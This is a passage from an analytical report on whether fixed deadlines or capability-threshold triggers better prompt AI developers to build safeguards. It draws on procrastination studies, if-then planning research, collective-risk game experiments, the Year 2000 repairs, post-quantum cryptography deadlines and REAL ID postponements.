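The two studies conflict on the effect of having no deadline. Tversky and Shafir's students were least likely to respond when they had no deadline, while the New Zealanders studied by Knowles and colleagues were most likely to. Knowles and colleagues had expected people without a deadline to remember eventually, but only three replies came in after the first month. In the first three days, 41 people without a deadline had already replied, compared with 34 who had a week and 21 who had a month. Knowles and colleagues suggest that the one-month deadline gave people permission to procrastinate. Their evidence on short deadlines is weaker, because the one-week group returned only eleven more surveys than the one-month group, which could easily be chance.

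An open-ended duty may therefore prompt quick action if people see it as urgent. A developer that thinks its next model could cross a threshold may start work at once, whereas a deadline five years away could make the same developer think it has plenty of time. But replying to a letter takes five minutes, and early enthusiasm would not be enough to finish a project that takes years.

Knowles and Servátka, in *Deadlines and procrastination*, advise allowing enough time to do the task but not so much that people put it off and forget. This advice is hard to follow for safeguards that take a long time to build. If strong information security takes three years, any feasible deadline is far enough away that people may put off the work. Dividing the work into stages would bring the first due date closer, but it would also introduce the risks that Bisin and Hyndman found with interim deadlines.

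### Teams and the midpoint

A fixed date may also help teams by prompting them to change their approach midway. For *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), Connie Gersick followed eight project teams from their first meeting to their last. The teams included students, bankers and hospital administrators, and their projects lasted from seven days to six months. Each team settled on an approach almost immediately and kept to it, sometimes with little to show for it, until about halfway between its first meeting and its deadline. It then switched to a new approach, often after fresh contact with the people who had commissioned the work. The new approach lasted until a final push near the end.

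The teams differed greatly in how often they met and how much they had done by the midpoint, so progress on the task does not explain the timing. Gersick compared the midpoint to an alarm clock that made members aware of how little time was left. The study covered only eight teams and had no comparison group without a deadline, but it suggests that a deadline can be useful long before it arrives by prompting a team to check whether its plan is working.

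A team working toward a capability threshold can't know when half its time has passed. It could use the middle of a forecast period, but the forecast may change. Suppose a developer expects a model to cross the threshold in 24 months and plans a review at month 12. At month 10, new test results suggest that the model will cross it at month 14. Under the new forecast, the midpoint was month 7, so the team has already missed it.

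A developer could instead review its plans when a model gets halfway to the threshold on some test. Everyone could observe that event, but it might not come at the midpoint of the time available. A model might take two years to get halfway and three months to get the rest of the way.

Scheduled reviews avoid both problems. Every six months, for example, managers could compare the latest forecast with the time still needed to complete a safeguard, and reconsider the plan if the two are close. Gersick's later case study of a start-up company, *Pacing Strategic Change* (1994), describes managers who reconsidered strategy at set times and also took certain actions when particular events occurred. A scheduled review prompts managers to reconsider the plan but lacks the pressure of an approaching due date, so its value depends on whether anyone has the authority to act on what it finds.

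### If-then plans

The best psychological evidence for triggers comes from research on *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if situation S arises, I will do R." Unlike ordinary goals, such as "I intend to do R", they specify when to act. In one experiment in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (1997), Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked students to write a report about their Christmas Eve within two days of it. About three-quarters of the students who had specified when and where they would write the report did so, compared with about a third of those who had not.

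In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants in total. On average, people with such plans did better than people without them by 0.65 standard deviations (*d* = 0.65). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. The plans are thought to help people notice the planned-for situation more readily when it arises and respond without having to deliberate again.

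Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) updated this work in *The When and How of Planning*, which covers 642 tests. Average effects ranged from *d* = 0.27 to *d* = 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At the lower figure, the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one. Effects were larger when the plan had a true if-then form, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

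A cue has to be specific enough for people to recognize it when it arrives. In a field experiment by Milkman and colleagues (2011), a company invited its employees to free on-site flu vaccination clinics. About 33 percent of employees who received only the clinic details got the vaccine. A prompt to write down a date and time raised this by about 4 percentage points, while a prompt to write down only a date raised it by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the larger effect was small compared with many found in the laboratory.

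These experiments support triggers less directly than they appear to, because many of the cues are themselves times, such as Tuesday at ten o'clock or the end of breakfast. Such cues are certain to occur and unmistakable. The students who decided when to write their Christmas reports had in effect given themselves a fixed date. A capability threshold may never be crossed, and developers have to run tests to find out whether it has been, often with ambiguous results. "If the model becomes dangerous, we will improve security" has a poor cue by the standards of this research. A score on a named test would be better, provided it tracks the danger reasonably well.

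The response also needs to be something a person can do on the spot. An if-then plan can get someone to make a phone call or sit down to write, but it cannot get a year of engineering done as soon as the cue arrives. For a slow safeguard, the plan should specify who takes the first step and tie that step to an earlier cue: "If any model scores above 40 percent on this test, the head of security will begin the upgrade that week." The psychological studies don't show how early that cue should come.

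### From one person to an organization

In most of these experiments, one person makes the plan, watches for the cue, does the work and benefits from it. An AI company divides these roles. The evaluation team may see the cue, while executives decide what it means, security engineers do the work, and product teams deal with any delay. An if-then plan helps an individual by removing the need to reconsider, but a company's executives can still reconsider at any time.

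A more serious limitation is that if-then plans work best for people who already want the goal but have trouble acting on it. They might help a company whose leaders want strong safeguards but keep attending to more urgent business. There is much less reason to expect them to help where some leaders would rather not build the safeguards at all.

Groups can benefit from if-then plans when their members want the same thing. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) studied small groups that had to decide how much more to invest in a failing project. Groups that planned to judge the project as neutral observers whenever they were about to make a decision were less likely to keep increasing their investment. Their choice resembles that of a company deciding whether to pause work on a model it has already paid to train. But the group members had no rival employers or separate budgets, and none stood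 to gain by denying that it was time to act on the plan.

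## Experiments on groups facing an uncertain threshold or an uncertain end date

Economists and psychologists study cooperation using games in which everyone loses money unless the group pays enough in total to prevent the loss, though each member would rather someone else paid. In some experiments, players don't know how much the group needs to pay, and in others they don't know when the game will end. The results suggest that not knowing the end date harms cooperation less than not knowing the amount needed.

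### How the game works

Many of the experiments use a version of the *collective-risk game*, which Milinski and colleagues developed in 2008:

1. Six anonymous players each receive €40.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They choose at the same time and then see what the others gave.
3. After the last round, the experimenters compare the total with a target, usually €120.
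4. If the group has reached the target, the players keep the money they have left. If it has fallen short, they lose most or all of that money. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

If everyone gives €2 in every round, the group reaches exactly €120 and each player keeps €20. If one player gives only €18 in total, the group misses the target, and with a penalty of 90 percent of the remaining money, that player keeps €2.20. A player who trusts the others to do their share therefore has no reason to give less.

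An uncertain target makes giving less worthwhile, as Barrett's model predicts. If the target could lie anywhere from €0 to €240 with equal probability and all six players give €20, each can expect €11. A player who gives only €18 while the others still give €20 can expect about €11.94.

### When players do not know where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss from crossing the threshold would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

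Their two 2014 papers give detailed figures for a game with ten players and one round of contributions. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. As in their theoretical example, each chip returned €0.05 to every player, and each player lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

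When players knew the group needed exactly 150 chips, groups bought 151 on average and eight out of ten avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they bought an average of 77, too few even for the lowest possible threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg then tried narrower ranges, with 100 students playing each version. Their model's dividing line was a range 15.8 chips wide.

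| Where the threshold could lie | Result for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were sure to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Nine were sure to suffer it, and one had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

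The sharpest change came between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, which fall on either side of the predicted line. Groups did worse with the wider range even though the lowest possible threshold fell from 145 chips to 140. Players' pledges also became less reliable. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, pledges had no detectable relationship to what players gave.

An uncertain threshold can still increase contributions. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014), another 100 students played a version with no catastrophe, in which chips brought only the small benefit to each member. Those groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when there was an uncertain threshold. The possibility of a catastrophe led a quarter of the players to buy some of the expensive chips, but every group except one still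 fell short of the minimum needed to avoid it.

The value of this extra effort depends on the safeguard. Each improvement in monitoring for misuse may reduce harm a little, so a vague warning that prompts some developers to do more would be useful. Security against a determined state is more like the game, because a developer that does half of what is necessary may still have its model weights stolen.

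### Unknown odds and the first move

Players in these experiments at least knew the odds, but AI developers have no agreed probability for each level at which a model might become dangerous. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when players don't know the odds either.

In this experiment, 180 students played the ten-round game in three versions. In the first, everyone knew that the target was €120. All ten groups reached it, giving €121.20 on average. In the second, the target was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. Average giving fell to €101.40, and only two of the ten groups gave €120 or more. In the third, a participant in another room distributed 52 balls among the 13 amounts however they liked, and one ball drawn after the game set the target. Players knew this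 procedure but not the distribution. Groups gave €83 on average, and none reached €120.

The second result is better than it looks, because the average group gave close to the best amount, which is about €100 with those odds. Protection against the highest targets costs more than it is worth, so a group does best by accepting some risk.

There is some doubt about how much harm the unknown odds did. After adjusting for players' proposals and first-round giving, the difference between known and unknown odds is not statistically significant. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* also notes that some experiments found that groups do worse with unknown odds, while others found no significant effect.

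A group's first-round contributions were a good predictor of its later ones. When the odds were unknown, the correlation between the two was 0.78. The least generous group gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the most generous gave €14 and €118. Players' non-binding proposals were much less informative, because groups in all three versions initially proposed a little over €120 on average, whatever they went on to give.

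Among players facing unknown odds, 40 percent said afterward that they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of players with a known target. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report covering two more versions of the game, found that groups that shared the burden unequally gave much less in total when uncertainty was high. Unequal shares made no detectable difference when the target was known.

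A generous start does not necessarily cause later generosity, since a group that happens to include several cooperative people will probably contribute generously throughout. But Dannenberg and colleagues argue that early contributions worked as a signal because they cost something, whereas anyone could propose a high target for free. By the same reasoning, a developer that visibly pays for an expensive safeguard early may influence its rivals more than one that publishes an ambitious policy.

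### When players do not know when the game will end

*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that bears most directly on missing dates. The experiment kept the target at 120 units of experimental money and varied only what players knew about when the game would end. The players were 246 people, mostly students at two Brussels universities, in 41 groups of six. Each had 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group missed the target, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would lose all their remaining money.

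Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For the others, from a certain point on, a virtual die roll after each round determined whether the game would continue. All the players knew that the average length was ten rounds.

| | Known end | Somewhat uncertain end | Very uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the game | Exactly 10 rounds | At least 8 rounds, then a 1 in 3 chance of ending after each | At least 6 rounds, then a 1 in 5 chance of ending after each |
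| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| When successful groups reached it, on average | Round 10 | Round 8 | Round 8 |
| Players in successful groups who gave exactly a fair share (20 units) | 44% | 31% | 19% |

Not knowing when the game would end led players to give more in the early rounds, but it did not clearly make groups less likely to succeed. The success rate was almost unchanged under slight uncertainty and lower under high uncertainty. However, differences as large as those among the three versions would arise by chance about half the time even if uncertainty had no effect. With so few groups, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large decline.

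The odds help explain the pattern. In the somewhat uncertain version, the game could not end before round 8, so a group that planned to finish by then was safe. Players seem to have treated the earliest possible end as their deadline. In the very uncertain version, a group that planned to finish in round 8 had a 36 percent chance of running out of time. To be safe, it had to finish by round 6, which required an average of 3.3 units per player per round, out of a maximum of 4. Players sped up, but not by that much. The 47 percent success rate may exaggerate the harm, because eight of the 15 games ended before round 8, while only five or six would be expected to end that early by chance.

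A known end date also caused problems. Contributions fell slightly after round 5 and recovered only in the last round. All the groups that failed came very close to the target. Their members apparently left too much to the end and then misjudged what the others would do.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* found the same tendency in computer simulations, where successful strategies put off giving for as long as possible. The most that players could give per round determined when they started, so this limit works like lead time. Six players giving 4 units each per round need five rounds to reach 120. If they know the game ends after round 10, they can wait until round 6. If it might end after round 6, they have to start by round 2 to be sure of reaching 120.

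The Brussels result contrasts with *The Timing of Suboptimality*, in which individuals facing an uncertain deadline did too little early on, possibly because they had to weigh immediate rewards against delayed ones. In the group game, nobody received anything until the end, so giving early cost no more than giving late. An AI developer faces a choice more like the individuals', because engineers who work on a safeguard this year are not working on a product that could earn money this year.

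In successful groups, players also gave more after the rest of the group had given more, but only when the end was uncertain. The proportion of players in these groups who gave less than a fair share rose from 19 percent with a known end to 31 percent with a very uncertain one, and more players gave extra to make up for them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that cautious people planned for a short game while others gambled on a long one. If AI developers behaved similarly, those who expected dangerous capabilities soon would pay for safeguards that also protected their more relaxed competitors.

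A group can therefore act early without a fixed deadline, at least if it knows how much it has to do and the earliest date by which it might need to finish. AI developers don't reliably know either. None of these experiments hid both the target and the end date, which would be closer to the developers' situation.

### Warnings that arrive midway

People may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such information can help a group that started under great uncertainty reach its target. The 240 participants, from a university in Western Australia, played the ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups initially knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some of these groups received an unexpected message that narrowed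 the range.

| What groups knew about the target | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning removed 70 percent of the uncertainty but had no detectable effect. The more precise one removed 90 percent and led groups to give significantly more in the second half. It probably improved their chances too, but the increase from 42 to 61 percent is not statistically significant with only ten groups in each version.

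Even with the precise warning, most groups settled for an even chance or a little better. Only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, which is $22 each, or $2 more per player than a fair share of $120. In the one-round game, groups facing a similarly narrow range had a 75 percent chance on average. One likely reason for the difference is that players in the one-round game had the precise information from the start, though Hurlstone and colleagues caution that the two games differ in several ways.

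A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports an experiment in which 750 adults played online in groups of five, again with 40 tokens each. Some groups began with a target between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

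In the second half, the warned groups gave significantly more than groups that had known from the beginning that the target was between 100 and 200. But only 28 percent of groups with the less precise warning and 36 percent of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens, compared with 28 percent of the groups that had faced the higher range throughout. Reaching 150 was very difficult in the time left, because five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds. A group that had given 60 in the first half needed to give 90 more.

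Some groups in the same experiment missed the target even though they knew what it was. All 25 groups that knew they needed 100 tokens reached that amount, but only 64 percent of the groups that knew they needed 150 did. The higher target required each player to give up three-quarters of their money on average. Developers might likewise agree on which safeguard they need and still be reluctant to pay for it.

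For AI, these results favor warnings that are both precise and early, but it may be hard to get both. Barrett and Dannenberg make this point about climate tipping points, where signals tend to come late and leave few options. If a model passes a test only just before it becomes dangerous, the test might locate the threshold precisely but leave too little time to build a safeguard that takes years.

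An intermediate target can also get a group to act earlier. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2011), summarized by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups with a known final target also had to reach a smaller one by the middle of the game. Contributions rose toward the midpoint, dropped sharply and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target than groups without an intermediate one. Interim deadlines did not help the individuals in Bisin and Hyndman's experiments, but in a group, an intermediate target may also reassure each member that the others are contributing.

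### Agreements at the last minute

Before developers can share the cost of a safeguard, they may have to negotiate who does what. When bargaining has a fixed deadline, agreements tend to cluster just before it. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports this pattern in laboratory experiments. Changing the bargaining conditions affected this clustering much less than it affected other aspects of the outcome. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Williams (1983) found that 70 percent of the court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

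Waiting can be a sensible bargaining tactic because the other side may give way first, and an offer made at the last moment leaves no time for a counteroffer. But the tactic can fail. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports that people with less time made opening proposals and concessions similar to those of people with more time, but more often failed to agree. This effect was stronger when their opening proposals conflicted more. An earlier deadline may therefore bring an earlier agreement in some cases and none in others.

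A last-minute settlement works well in court because the settlement itself ends the dispute. An agreement to build a safeguard only starts the work, so negotiators have to reach it early enough to leave time for building. If the only deadline is for having the safeguard in place, they may spend most of that time bargaining. A separate, earlier deadline for the agreement would help prevent this.

Negotiators facing a capability threshold have no last day to wait for. They might settle sooner, just as the Brussels players gave sooner when the game could end without notice, or they might bargain indefinitely. The bargaining experiments don't show which would happen, because their participants knew when time would run out.

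### How far the results apply to AI developers

The participants had little at stake. Those in the 2014 experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues earned about €15 on average, whereas an AI company that delays a model may give up a lot of revenue. Most were also students, but this may matter less than it seems, because the 750 online participants in the later experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, aged 18 to 79, were also less likely to reach a demanding target when its location was uncertain.

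The players also started with equal amounts of money and faced equal losses. AI developers differ in wealth, how far their models have advanced and how much they would lose by slowing down, so they may disagree about what a fair share is. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues summarize, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) created inequality by making three of six players give the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three gave nothing. The players who had kept their money continued to give much less than the others. Groups did much better when players could announce how much they intended to give, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to believe them. Unequal developers might therefore cooperate if they can discuss how much each should give up, but everyone in that experiment knew the target.

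The most important difference between these games and AI capability thresholds is who controls the threshold. In all the games, the experimenters or a random draw set the target, and the players could not change it. Nobody could dispute whether the group had reached it, and the penalty followed automatically. An AI company that writes, tests and revises its own threshold, however precise, does not face the same pressure unless a regulator, an insurer or a major customer can penalize a breach.

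## The historical record of programs run to a fixed date

Few real programs have a deadline as firm as the targets in the laboratory games. The Year 2000 computer repairs had one, and they are the usual example of what a fixed date can achieve. Governments have also set their own deadlines, then moved some of them to earlier or later dates.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a person born in 1950. In 1999, a program could find the person's age by subtracting 50 from 99, which gives 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 0 and get −50. It was almost impossible to predict whether a program would then carry on regardless, store the wrong number and corrupt its records, or stop working.

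The certainty of the date did not get people to start early. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years in 1971 and warned in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. The US House of Representatives held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, and organizations did most of the work between about 1995 and 1999. Some of the earlier delay may have been reasonable, because programmers could assume that somebody would replace their systems before the end of the century.

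The US federal government kept the most detailed progress figures. From May 1997, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required 24 major departments and agencies to report quarterly on their mission-critical systems. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the government as starting slowly and doing much better as the date approached.

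| When | Mission-critical federal systems that agencies reported as ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| End of March 1999 | 92% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The early reports were too optimistic. Ferris (1997) reported in *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* that no agency told OMB in the first round of reports that it was behind schedule. The agencies expected to spend $2.8 billion on 7,649 systems, but federal spending eventually reached about $8.34 billion. In its second report, OMB judged that only eight of the 24 agencies appeared to be making enough progress.

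In early 1998, OMB moved agencies' interim deadline for repairing their systems from December to September 1998, and their deadline for having them back in operation from November to March 1999. This left nine months for late work, and many agencies needed it. GAO (1999) found that 11 of the 24 agencies had missed the March date for at least some of their systems. According to a White House (1999) statement, 163 civilian and 245 defense systems had later completion dates. OMB planned to require monthly reports naming the unfinished systems and giving a timetable for completing them.

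Missing the March 1999 interim date did little harm. Late agencies still had time to finish and a strong reason to, because nobody could postpone the final date. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiments, by contrast, people who missed an interim deadline lost money they could not recover, and many gave up.

Many other countries started later. When the United Nations brought national coordinators together in December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates. The US coordinator, John Koskinen, thought that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN and the World Bank had helped set up between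 the two meetings, said countries cooperated mainly because they all faced the same threat with an "unmovable deadline" and because a country gained little from repairing its own systems if a neighbor it depended on failed.

Nobody knows what the repairs cost worldwide. The Senate committee cited an estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, and estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion for the world.

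Little failed on the day, and organizations fixed most problems quickly. A US military system for processing satellite intelligence broke down and did not fully recover until 3 January. Equipment that warns airports of dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. The true number of failures was certainly higher than the official one. Willemssen (2000) notes in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that the government could not require private companies to report every incident. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no failures, although reliable news services had reported many there.

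### What besides the date got people to act

Australia's Treasury observed at the time that the timing of the Y2K problem was "known precisely", which gave firms time to plan (The Canberra Times, *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). But every organization faced the same date, so the date cannot explain why some began serious work years before others, and other pressures help explain the difference.

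Some managers preparing for Y2K had something to lose well before 2000. An online post called *Y2K* quotes Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led consulting teams on the repairs, as saying that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get critical systems certified for 2000. The certification would let auditors approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would continue. The clients then demanded assurances from their own suppliers. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle cards that expired after 1999. Managers who give extra weight to the present may care more about a fine next month than a much larger loss in three years.

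Disclosure rules were less effective at first. A US Senate report from February 1999 describes the information that public companies had disclosed by March 1998 as disappointing. Some companies left the problem out because they did not consider it a material threat. Fear of lawsuits also discouraged companies from sharing what they knew about faulty products. In October 1998, Congress limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness, and GAO reports that companies then shared more.

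A House subcommittee graded federal agencies on public report cards, which the Department of Energy said got the attention of its senior managers. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funding, and agencies could rehire retired programmers without the usual cut in pay or pension.

People could also see the failure in advance by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. One reader of the online post thought this must have been the decisive factor, because each organization could easily find out what would happen if it did nothing. An AI developer can test its current models but has no comparable way to test the model it will build in two years.

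The date and these pressures probably depended on each other. An auditor could ask whether a client could still operate in January 2000 because everyone knew what would change that month. The closest thing to a test of the date alone is the quarter century after Bemer's first warning, when people knew the date but faced few of these pressures, and did little. The comparison is imperfect because the date was also much further away.

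Two other features made the Year 2000 problem easier than many AI problems. An organization that paid for a repair got most of the benefit, since its own systems would otherwise fail, so it had less reason to leave the work to others. The repairs also needed no long-term research, as OMB pointed out in its comments on GAO's review. In those comments, OMB called the problem much simpler than computer security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline.

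### Whether the repairs were necessary

Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that much of the effort may have been wasted, because countries that did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem, yet neither had serious failures. Quiggin argues that, except for a few critical systems, most organizations should have waited for failures and then fixed them.

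Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in time. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999 and the rest in 2000, so 2000 should have brought about twice as many as 1999. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But many organizations had already repaired their most important systems, and failures often went unreported, which weakens this inference. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Year 2000 problems, and the public knew about almost none of them. These companies had evidently fixed the problems without much trouble, though, which supports Quiggin's view of ordinary systems.

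Officials replied that late starters benefited from the work of countries that started early. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected this to rise above $4. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Early testing also showed where repairs were unnecessary. The Senate committee notes that the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment fell from 2–3 percent in early 1999 to 0.001 percent by the end of the year. Multinational companies also repaired their facilities abroad, and some late starters set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

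The reply is plausible, but having fewer computers does not fully explain why some countries spent so little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's spending index adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, and it still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Quiggin asks why Australia did not also wait for better tools. One answer is that somebody had to pay for the early tools and tests, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting.

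Both sides had positions to defend, since officials were judging programs they had run or overseen and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, notes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious research on the costs and benefits. The case for repairing large systems that relied on dates is strong, because tests repeatedly found real faults in them, but the case for checking every office and small business is much weaker.

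Even if Quiggin is right about the waste, the Year 2000 repairs show that institutions can mobilize before a fixed date. They also show how institutions can do too much. Quiggin points out that a manager who approved unnecessary checks had little to fear, because an uneventful New Year would look like a success, while refusing them could bring blame and a lawsuit if anything failed.

### Calendar years for a danger without a date

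Replacing today's encryption is closer to the AI case, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Most secure communication relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for both. Governments set dates for agencies to switch to it, although they could have tied the switch to a quantum computer reaching some level of ability, much like a capability threshold.

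The main reason is that the harm can begin before the capability exists. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, warns that adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A rule that took effect when the first machine capable of decrypting that data appeared would be too late to protect it.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for when to start the switch. If a quantum computer will arrive in year *Q*, the switch takes *m* years and the data must stay secret for *s* years, the switch should begin by *Q* − *m* − *s*. With an arrival in 2040, a six-year switch and data that must stay secret for ten years, work should have begun by 2024. This is the earlier calculation of a start date, *T* − *L*, with an extra term for how long the information remains sensitive. It still requires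 a guess about *Q*, but when the switch is slow and the data must stay secret for a long time, a wide range of guesses can justify starting now.

The US order sets two deadlines for the government's high-value assets and high-impact systems, excluding national security systems. According to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*, agencies must switch to post-quantum cryptography by 31 December 2030 for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, and by 31 December 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. It makes sense for key establishment to come first, because an adversary can record a key exchange today and break it later, but cannot forge a signature until it has a capable quantum computer.

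The order also gives agencies work to do well before 2030. OMB had 90 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to review inventories of their important systems and submit migration plans. Officials must also propose rules that would hold government contractors to the same cryptographic standards. This could extend the effect of the dates to many private companies, as auditors' letters did in the 1990s.

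Technical standards use similar dates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved the final version of its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 21 October. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates the two main vulnerable methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, at all approved key sizes after 2030, which means it discourages their use without yet forbidding it. In 2025, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre set deadlines of 2028 for completing plans, 2031 for the most important changes and 2035 for the whole migration.

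The US has moved its dates for post-quantum migration earlier. Mondaq's *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the previous target as 2035, though that covered federal systems more broadly. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the White House's reason for the change, "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry." Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, finds the same trend internationally, tracking dates in 24 jurisdictions and reporting that regulators keep choosing earlier ones.

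A government can therefore set a date for an uncertain event and revise it as forecasts change. If people expect any revision to make the date earlier, they have no reason to wait for a postponement. But the date can't be moved so early that too little time is left to do the work.

Adoption so far is uneven. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a review by MITRE, a US research organization, which found that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping while post-quantum signatures lagged behind. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, said in October 2025 that post-quantum key exchange already protected more than half of the human traffic it carried. Much of that came from browser makers that had turned the feature on by default. These few companies could update millions of devices, and they did so before the 2026 order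 set a government deadline. Signatures are a better test of whether deadlines work because adopting them requires more parties to act. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST published guidance in October 2026 to help agencies choose which systems to change first. It will be several years before anyone can tell whether the agencies finish in time.

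### Dates that lawmakers moved later

The US REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum standards for the driver's licenses that people use to board domestic flights and enter certain federal buildings. Repeated postponements delayed airport enforcement by 17 years, from the original date of May 2008 to May 2025.

The states, which issue the licenses, were the main obstacle at first. Many state legislatures passed laws or resolutions opposing the program over cost or privacy. The Department of Homeland Security granted extensions and moved the date for full compliance to 2011 and then to January 2013. In December 2012, the department found that only 13 states met the standards. Each extension gave willing states more time, but it also showed the others that they could refuse without consequences.

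The department then began enforcing the law in stages, starting with restricted areas of federal buildings, and set October 2020 as the date for air travelers. All 50 states were issuing compliant licenses by September 2020. The early stages probably made the 2020 date more believable, because states could see the department already turning away noncompliant licenses.

Travelers were slower to comply. The pandemic closed many licensing offices in 2020, and the department postponed the October date by a year, then to May 2023 and finally to May 2025. According to its figures, the share of licenses and identity cards that met the standards rose only from 43 percent in spring 2021 to about 56 percent in January 2024. Slow uptake also had other causes, since many people replace a license only when it expires and travelers can use a passport instead. But people who put off getting a compliant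 license in 2020, 2021 and 2023 lost nothing by waiting. Even after enforcement began, travelers without an accepted document could often fly after additional identity checks.

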